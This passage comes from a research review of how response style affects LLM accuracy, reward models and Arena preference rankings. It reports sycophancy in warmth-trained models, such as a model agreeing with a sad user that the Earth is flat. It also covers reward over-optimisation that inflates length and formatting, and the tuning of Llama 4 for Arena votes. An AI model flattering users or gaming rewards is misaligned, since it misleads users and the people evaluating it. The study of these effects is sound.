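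This works only if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of tone. Length can easily break the first condition. A model may add an example when it lengthens an answer, then remove that example when it shortens the answer. The second rewrite then doesn't cancel the unwanted change, and the apparent effect of length includes the value of the example.

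*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this double rewriting to change the length, structure or jargon of responses to 100 questions from Arena, then compared people's preferences with those of reward models. The mismatch was above 50% for jargon but only about 15% for structure. People therefore seem to share much of the reward models' preference for structure, but little of their preference for jargon. The shared preference could still be reasonable, because structure can make an answer easier to use.

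Even with a perfect rewriting tool, experimenters would still have to decide what counts as content. "This treatment may help" and "this treatment will help" differ in tone, but they are also different claims. Readers who trust an answer less when it includes "I am not sure" are using the information the hedge is meant to give. They are wrong to do so only if the hedge is unrelated to how likely the answer is to be right, as when an experimenter adds it at random.

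Formatting can carry information too. A heading such as "Most common cause" shows the reader how to rank the items below it, and bold type on a warning may prevent an accident. Experimenters can keep every word the same by having a program add or remove only the bold type. They would still need to ask readers what they learned, since a reader who skims may remember the warning only when it is in bold.

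## Whether changing a model's style changes its accuracy

Style can cause readers to misjudge an answer, but it may also affect whether the answer is correct. A language model generates content and style together, one token at a time, so an instruction to be brief or friendly could also change the claims in its answer.

Researchers test whether style affects accuracy by asking a model the same benchmark questions twice and changing only the style, through an instruction or extra training. If style and accuracy are independent, the two scores should differ only by chance. For example, in *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave 133 competition mathematics problems to Claude Opus 4.7, once with free-form answers and once with answers in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. The model solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, so its score fell from 96.2%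 to 91.0%. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that JSON lowered accuracy.

### Side effects of style instructions

An instruction to change one trait often changes others. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked out 12 traits that developers often request, such as "concise", "expert" and "friendly". They gave three small models the opening messages of conversations, with and without an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response". One of the three, Qwen3-8B, also judged which of the two responses showed more of each trait. Pairing each of the 12 instructions with each of the 12 traits gives 144 win rates, where 50% means the instruction had no effect on that trait.

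Responses written under the "concise" instruction seemed more expert than the neutral ones only 25.6% of the time, and more helpful only 23.2%. Some effects were asymmetric. Asking for expertise made responses seem more efficient (66.0% of the time), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

Cho and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds the missing trait to the instruction. The other, called steering, adds a pattern associated with that trait to the model's internal activity as it writes. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B's responses beat the neutral ones on each trait.

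| Method | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Concise" | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| "Concise and expert" | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| "Concise", with steering towards expertise | 36.7% | 66.0% |

Both remedies made the responses seem expert again, but the responses no longer seemed more concise than the neutral ones. Other traits combined well. Qwen3-8B seemed polite more often when told to be "polite and efficient" (98.3%) than when told only to be "polite" (69.7%).

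The study measures only how expert a response appears. Cho and colleagues did not run a correctness benchmark, so the concise responses may have been as accurate as the neutral ones. The judge may also have rated responses as more expert because they were longer.

### Short answers and false premises

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that brevity can reduce accuracy. It tested 17 models on factual questions, some based on satire and false stories, using system prompts that were either neutral or asked for a brief answer. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. Asking for brevity made 11 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with a drop of up to 20%. The other six showed no significant change.

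Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room to reject a false claim. Naming a country takes one word, while a proper correction has to explain that the story is untrue. But lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "No such plan exists" is only four words. A model may also take a request for brevity to mean that the user wants a direct answer. Under either explanation, brevity should do less harm when the question has no false premise.

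*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that requiring brief answers can make large models more accurate. Out of 1,485 benchmark problems, Hakim picked the 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. Four larger models answered 40.2% of these correctly under ordinary instructions. Their accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points when they had to be brief (under 50 words for mathematics, for instance). Hakim's explanation is that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

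This result is weak evidence about the effect of brevity in general. Hakim chose problems on which large models did badly, so many changes to the prompt might have raised their scores. The experiment did not cover the other 1,370 problems, where brief answers could have lowered accuracy.

### Fixed formats and room to reason

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Markdown, the closest of the four to ordinary chat formatting, lowered their accuracy by about 2.9 points, and JSON by about 5.1. But three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of format in 43 of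 48 scenarios.

Fan nevertheless found a large loss of accuracy for Haiku 4.5 on 100 hard mathematics problems. The JSON version required the model to fill in a long form, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A third version asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions.

| Model | Free form | Detailed prose | JSON |
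|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's loss in accuracy came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. Haiku also lost no accuracy when the JSON form was short and had a single field for reasoning. GPT-4o mini never reached the original limit, and raising the limit hardly improved its accuracy.

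Fan argues that stronger models have enough spare capacity to reason and fill in a form at the same time. Sonnet's result supports this, but when Fan later repeated the JSON test, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Even so, the evidence that Sonnet can fill in the long form without losing accuracy is weaker than the table suggests.

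A format can reduce accuracy by leaving less room to reason. A model has to work out a hard answer in the text it writes, unless it reasons in a hidden scratchpad first. In another of Fan's tests, GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the problems in free form but 17.0% when the JSON form had a field only for the answer. Adding a field for reasoning raised its score to 58.7%. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted responses were shorter than the free-form ones. Right answers became wrong least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of the time when responses shrank or grew the most.

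Letting the model reason before it formats the answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad also nearly eliminated the loss on the mathematics, science and logic questions, so models that reason this way by default should be less affected. The scratchpad did not help with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX lowered the quality of the prose.

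### Training models to be warm

Brevity and formatting requirements limit what a model can write, but a model can be friendly and still have room to give the right answer, so any loss of accuracy from warmth needs a different explanation.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the responses in a warmer style while preserving the facts. They trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions.

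After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The warm models did even worse when the user added something personal. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

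Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Loss of general ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who reran only those benchmarks would have missed most of the problem.
- **Shorter responses.** Warm responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length lowered the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
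- **The training itself.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13.
- **The method of adding warmth.** Instructing three models to be warm, without any training, also tended to raise error rates, but by less and not consistently.

Training models on cold responses is the most important check, because it suggests that the change of tone reduced accuracy. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth, and they did not train any models on the original, unrewritten responses.

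### Whether warmth or retraining caused the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that missing comparison. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on either the original responses or warm rewrites. They also used a different set of 4,803 examples, most of which resembled the test questions, to train the models to be warm. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across the three models.

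| Test | Original responses | Warm rewrites | Warm, test-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |

Training on the original responses reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. The last column shows that a model can become warmer and keep its accuracy, although training on similar questions may have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

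This does not fully explain the earlier result, because cold training on the same kind of conversations did little harm in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They used about a tenth as many conversations, and their cold models were much larger. Heavy retraining may damage small models whatever the tone, while lighter retraining may damage larger ones mainly when it makes them warm. The tests also differed, since Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, which give a model less opportunity to soften or avoid a correction. Training larger models on the original responses and giving them open-ended questions would help settle the matter.

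Shi and colleagues did find that warm training on examples resembling a test of honesty lowered the three models' scores on that test by 9 to 23 points. The test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. They also trained models on the same prompts with varied tones: direct answers for mathematics, firm ones where users might want agreement, and warm ones only for emotional support. These models scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones.

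Telling a model to be warm, without training it to be, had mixed effects on accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of that drop could come from the scoring, which looks for an exact match and may reject a right answer in chatty wording. The same instructions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, but halved its score on medical reasoning. GPT-4o mini scored highest on trivia when the prompt asked it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

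### Why warmth may bring agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to link warmth with agreement from people, who often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If warm language and agreement often occur together in a model's training text, training the model to be warmer may also make it agree more often. Human raters may strengthen this link by rewarding warmth over correctness.

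Some sample responses fit this explanation. The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes a warm version of Mistral-Small's answer to a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologises for an earlier mix-up and tells the user "You're absolutely right", although the user had not corrected it. It then names John Swinney, when the right answer is Alex Salmond. The model seems to have learned phrases for conceding a point along with the friendly tone.

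The rewriting instructions may also have been a more direct cause of agreement. GPT-4o's instructions were to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, and a model trained on the rewrites could learn to validate the user's beliefs too. If so, the experiment shows that one kind of warmth reduces accuracy, and a model trained on examples of kind but firm disagreement might avoid this.

Research on safety offers some support for this. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a form of training that made every model tested both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on MMLU. The study also compared the patterns of internal activity associated with warmth and with compliance with harmful requests. The overlap was large in Llama-3.1-8B but already small in the Mistral and Qwen models before training, so a shared internal pattern is unlikely to explain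 the connection in every model.

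## How preferences differ between people, and from what people say they want

A leaderboard score summarises the votes of many people, but may describe a preference that few of them share. Suppose half of all users choose a response with emojis 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Responses with emojis then win half of their battles, and an analyst who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that users don't care about emojis.

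Preferences vary with the task, as the VibeCheck results for technical and writing prompts suggest. They also vary a little with expertise, as in MultiPref. Even people with the same task and expertise can have different tastes.

### How widely tastes vary on Arena

Fradkin and colleagues estimated this variation from the same Arena votes that they used to value accuracy and style. They assumed that users' tastes for each feature follow a bell curve and estimated its average and standard deviation in logits. For tables, the average is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.78, which implies that about 42% of users dislike tables.

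| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation across users | Average user chooses it | Users who prefer the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 0.39 | 0.30 | 60% | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 54% | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 52% | 46% |

The average user chooses the response with a table 54% of the time, but on this curve only 16% of users would choose it between 50% and 58% of the time. A user one standard deviation above the average would choose it 72% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below would choose it 35% of the time.

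The researchers do not track individual users, so they infer the spread of tastes from patterns across battles. If users disagree strongly about tables, for example, accuracy and length will predict votes less well when only one response has a table. In tests on simulated votes, the method recovered the larger spreads well but was unreliable for small ones, such as the spread of tastes for a positive tone. The figures of 42% and 46% also depend on the assumption that tastes follow a bell curve. If a small group hated tables and everyone else mildly liked them, the true share of users who dislike them would be lower.

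### Choosing a response for each user

A router is a program that chooses which model's response a user sees. Fradkin and colleagues collected responses from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users by drawing their tastes from the estimated curves. They compared two routers with a service that always uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. Both routers have access to all ten responses before choosing, but only one has access to the user's tastes.

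| Method | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average benchmark index of the chosen models |
|---|---|---|
| Always use Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 70 |
| Choose for the average user, given the prompt | 54% | 68 |
| Choose for the individual user, given the prompt | 65% | 63 |

The router that uses information about the user wins more often with models that score lower on benchmarks. Its responses are not necessarily less accurate, because it accounts for the judged accuracy of each response. If each user had to keep one model for every prompt, the best choice for 53% of users would be a model other than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

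Differences between models explain only part of the gain. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, and one may suit a particular user better than another. When the router with information about the user chose among ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it still won 61% of the time.

A service could also tell one model what the user likes. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into up to four instructions, such as "Do not use any emojis." With these instructions, Gemini won 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the router on the same 100 prompts. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement. The calculation counts a link whether or not it works, so the real benefit could be smaller.

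The win rates are predictions from the estimated tastes, not counts of votes on these responses. They apply to real users only if those users choose as the equation assumes.

### Rankings for individual Arena users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) instead uses real votes, from the 115 people in an early Arena dataset who had voted in at least 25 battles. It ranks the models separately for each person and compares each ranking with the one for all users. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every battle, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. On the Bradley–Terry figures, the ranking for all users barely predicts a typical user's own ranking.

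Both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste cannot explain why they disagree. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but a simpler explanation is that it is more sensitive to chance when votes are scarce. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and the dataset has 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A model that happens to win all six battles has no finite Bradley–Terry score, whereas its Elo rating can rise by at most 32 points per battle.

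Even the correlation of 0.43 may understate how much people agree. If everyone had identical tastes, rankings based on so few votes would still differ from the overall ranking. One could test this by building artificial users, each from 59 battles drawn at random from the whole dataset, and measuring how far their rankings diverge.

Some of the divergence may still be real. The researchers predicted each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts, and their errors were smaller than when they predicted the average for everyone (35% smaller for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry). However, they tested this on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's design by its results on the same 18, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

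### What people say they want and what they reward

An evaluator could ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their votes. The PRISM dataset can be used to compare what people say they want with how they rate responses. Before talking to any models, participants completed a survey in which they rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety from 0 to 100. They then wrote prompts, saw up to four responses to each, and rated every response.

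*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares the survey answers of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 responses. The researchers measured twelve features of each response. Seven were rough text measures of qualities in the survey, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for factual content. The other five, including length and formatting, were not mentioned in the survey. The table shows the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features, among responses to the same prompt and with the model held constant.

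| Feature | Quality in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text measures did. But PRISM's models had instructions to keep their responses under 50 words, and the median response had 57. A longer response was often a few sentences rather than one or two, so the result does not imply that people want very long answers.

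Participants who gave a quality more importance did not, on average, put more weight on the text measure of it. This doesn't prove that people misjudge their own priorities. The text measures may be at fault, since a response can contain many numbers and still be wrong. The researchers therefore also measured how strongly other participants had perceived each quality in the model's responses. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. This link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality.

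Participants also tended to think longer responses were more factual and informative, so someone who asked for facts and then favored longer responses may have seen no contradiction.

### Whether questionnaires could replace votes

A questionnaire about broad qualities would be a poor replacement for votes. Almost everyone wants the same broad qualities, with average importance ratings of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for good writing. These answers don't help predict which of two helpful, factual and well-written responses a person will choose. A questionnaire also can't detect a taste that its questions don't cover. Even participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

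A more concrete question, such as "Do you want shorter answers?", might work better than "How important is it that answers are informative?" Participants could comment in their own words after each conversation, and those who asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. This evidence covers only a minority of participants. The program that searched the comments found requests for shorter responses from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, but it missed most indirect requests.

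People's stated wishes are stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back after two years and showed them what they had originally written about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. A questionnaire can therefore record what people think they want from a model. But votes show which responses people choose, and replacing them with a questionnaire about general qualities would lose most of the information about length and layout.

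### Why two studies disagree about the value of knowing the user

In the routing simulation, knowing the user's tastes raised the predicted win rate from 54% to 65%. But in PRISM, personal information barely helped predict ratings. A statistical model without it put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order, and the table shows how much various additions changed that figure.

| Addition | Change in percentage points |
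|---|---|
| The person's comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which models the person liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's survey priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A more flexible statistical model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Part of the gap comes from what each study measures. The PRISM figure covers all pairs of responses, including many that most people would rank the same way. A router can search ten responses for one that suits an unusual taste, so the same knowledge about a user may improve its results more. This makes the gains hard to compare directly, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

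The simulation gives the router each user's exact tastes, and the equation that guides the router's choice also decides which response wins. If that equation is wrong about real people, the error affects both steps, so it cannot show up as a lower win rate. When the simulated service instead had to learn users' tastes from their choices between pairs of responses, 40 choices raised its win rate to 60%. With only ten choices, and without seeing the responses before picking a model, it won 51% of the time. Under these conditions, the simulation also predicts little benefit from personal information.

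Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether a service could infer users' preferences from the way they write. Their best method produced 1.79 wins for every loss against an unpersonalised model. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had randomly assigned each writing style a fixed preference. The result shows that a program can learn a link between style and preference if one exists, but it doesn't show that real users have such a link.

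PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each, which is too few to measure one person's tastes well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* still finds lasting differences between people across the whole group. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants consistently preferred shorter responses, the same share as on Arena.

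The researchers could not reliably tell who those people were. They estimated each person's tastes twice, from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. When they simulated participants with lasting differences of the size they had found, the correlations were still below 0.05. So little data should therefore produce a near-zero correlation even if people do differ. More conversations might make personal information useful, but the study found no clear improvement as the number of earlier conversations grew from one to five or more.

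As with users who seem indifferent to accuracy, the Arena estimates cannot distinguish lasting tastes from those that change with the occasion. The difference matters for a router, which could learn that one person always wants a table and another never does. If someone wants a table half the time, their past choices would not show whether they want one today. The simulation by Fradkin and colleagues assumes that tastes last.

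In PRISM, the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. If the same is true on Arena, a good part of the estimated spread comes from variation between a user's own conversations, and a service could not learn it as a trait of that user. Some of it may depend on the request, which is available to a router. For example, people preferred longer responses more strongly when their prompts were longer.

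People also judge the same text differently on different occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that one person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same short greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. But people may not have much of a preference about a greeting, and they may use a rating scale differently from day to day while still ranking responses in the same order.

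Direct comparisons avoid the problem with the scale, but they are not fully stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had originally called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is plausible. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found a similar pattern in moral choices between patients, with 404 people answering less consistently on harder cases. People may also be most likely to reverse their decisions about style when the choice is close.

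### A test with returning participants

To test personalisation on real people, Kirk and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the PRISM ratings of all participants together, and another that also learned a separate set of preferences for each participant. Returning participants then wrote new prompts and chose among four unlabelled responses.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
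| Trained with individual preferences | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% |
| Original model with a description of the user | 17.7% |

The difference between the top two models corresponds to a win rate of about 53% in direct comparisons and was only borderline statistically significant. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, the router tailored to the individual user beat the router for the average user 62% of the time. The real test was more limited, with a small model and ratings from a few conversations two years earlier, but it is still the better guide to what a service could achieve with that amount of data.

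Adding a description of the user made the original model less popular, although instructions about style had worked well in the simulation. Much of the loss came from shorter responses. Kirk and colleagues also left the model to infer a suitable style from the user's demographic details, either alone or with a profile written by GPT-4o, whereas the simulated users' instructions named the style directly.

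Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the role of each participant and rank the four models. When it read the participants' own conversations, its overall ranking matched the human one except that it swapped the top two models. But it identified the individual participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. A simulation can therefore closely reproduce the average preference and still be wrong about most individuals' favourites.

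## What happens when models are tuned to win votes

Developers use preference data to train models as well as to rank them, and training can push a trait much further than voters wanted.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model scores longer responses higher, responses get longer, and they may keep growing past the length people like best.

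The reward model learned from responses that people had compared, so it can only extrapolate to responses outside the range of those. In an invented example, people compare responses of 1,000 and 2,000 characters, and the longer one wins 56% of the time. The reward model learns to add 0.25 logits to a response's score for every extra 1,000 characters, but people prefer longer responses only up to 4,000 characters, and past that point they prefer shorter ones. The table shows how responses of different lengths would do against one of 2,000 characters.

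| Length in characters | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 44% |
| 4,000 | 62% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 17% |

A developer who checked the model at 4,000 characters would find that people liked it more than before. Training past that point keeps raising the reward, but people like the responses less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Developers often limit it with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones.

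### How a mild preference for length tripled it

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, measured how much training can amplify a trait. They collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators and trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on those in 13 other languages. In the English data, the preferred response was on average 9% longer than the rejected one for general prompts, 11% longer for science and 19% longer for programming. In the multilingual data, it was only 4% longer.

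The researchers then trained Llama-3.3-70B with each reward model and, for comparison, with an older one. The table shows averages for each model's responses to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. An LLM judge scores the responses.

| Reward model used in training | Characters | Headings | Bold phrases | List items | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
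| English | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Older | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

With the English reward model, responses became more than three times as long and had 15 times as many headings. Even the preferred programming responses, the longest group in the training data, averaged only 2,285 characters.

Training with the multilingual reward model left response length almost unchanged but doubled the number of headings. In that model's data, preferred responses had more than three times as many headings as rejected ones. The relative gap was smaller in the English data, yet headings increased far more. The direction of a preference in the data is therefore a useful warning, but its size is a poor guide to how much training will change the responses.

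RM-Bench, the test that pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles, also gave some warning. When both responses were concise, the English reward model chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was more detailed, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. But the older reward model scored much lower than the English one on RM-Bench's hard comparisons (48.0% against 71.1%), and training with the older model lengthened responses by only 18%. RM-Bench can therefore reveal a bias towards style, but it doesn't predict how far training will exploit that bias. The training prompts also differed between reward models, which may have affected the result.

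The higher Arena-Hard scores do not show whether the long responses were better, because LLM judges may favor length, as the reward model does. The multilingual version gained 7.4 points without its responses getting longer. The English version scored another 17.2 points higher, which could come from better content, a judge's preference for longer answers, or both.

One prompt was a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a system for writing music as letters. The original Llama gave a tune and three paragraphs of explanation. The version trained with the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may find the additions helpful and that other users can skip them. But the longer response also contains an error that a beginner would be unlikely to notice. It describes an apostrophe as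 raising a note by a semitone, when in ABC it raises the note by an octave.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its launch post, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second but was not the version people could download. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

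On 8 April, Arena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The difference in ranks may exaggerate the difference in appeal, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

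Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

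*Feedback Forensics* gave the downloadable version the prompts from the published battles and had an LLM judge compare its responses with those of the Arena version. A positive strength means the Arena version showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| More actively engages with the user | 0.95 |
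| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version wrote the more verbose response in at least 97% of pairs, but it doesn't measure how much longer those responses were. Arena votes from 2024 favoured verbosity with a strength of only 0.16. The Arena version was also somewhat worse at following the format users asked for, which is a failure to do the task as well as a difference in style.

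Meta could have produced these traits by training the model on votes, giving it examples in this style or choosing the most popular of several versions, and it is unclear from the traits alone which it did. The traits also may not explain the whole gap in rank, since Arena's adjustment for length and formatting moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. Part of that version's remaining appeal may have come from tone, because it fell when Arena also controlled for sentiment and emojis. The two versions may also have differed in substance.

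Presentation also affected Llama 4's results on correctness benchmarks. Artificial Analysis at first did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Maverick rose from 49 to 50 on the Intelligence Index, and Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, largely because of this change.

### Choosing among private versions

Developers can also tune a model to Arena by testing several versions there and releasing the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten during the study period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

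Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good. Each score has error because it is based on a limited number of votes, and the highest score usually belongs to a version that was lucky. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. But a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

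The size of the benefit is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in one passage that testing ten simulated versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena objects that these figures depend on how widely the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

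A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the only advantage is luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about six points. On average, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage.

New votes would not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. The researchers also submitted two versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, although their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Arena considers it useful for developers to find the version that people prefer. That is a good argument if the preferred version gives better answers, but if the versions differ mainly in length and enthusiasm, choosing the winner can over-optimise style without any further training.

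Arena also rejected the charge that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity. It planned to state this more explicitly. If more than ten versions were tested at once, it would also mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

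Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they receive from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much this helps by training three copies of a small model on different data mixtures.

| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

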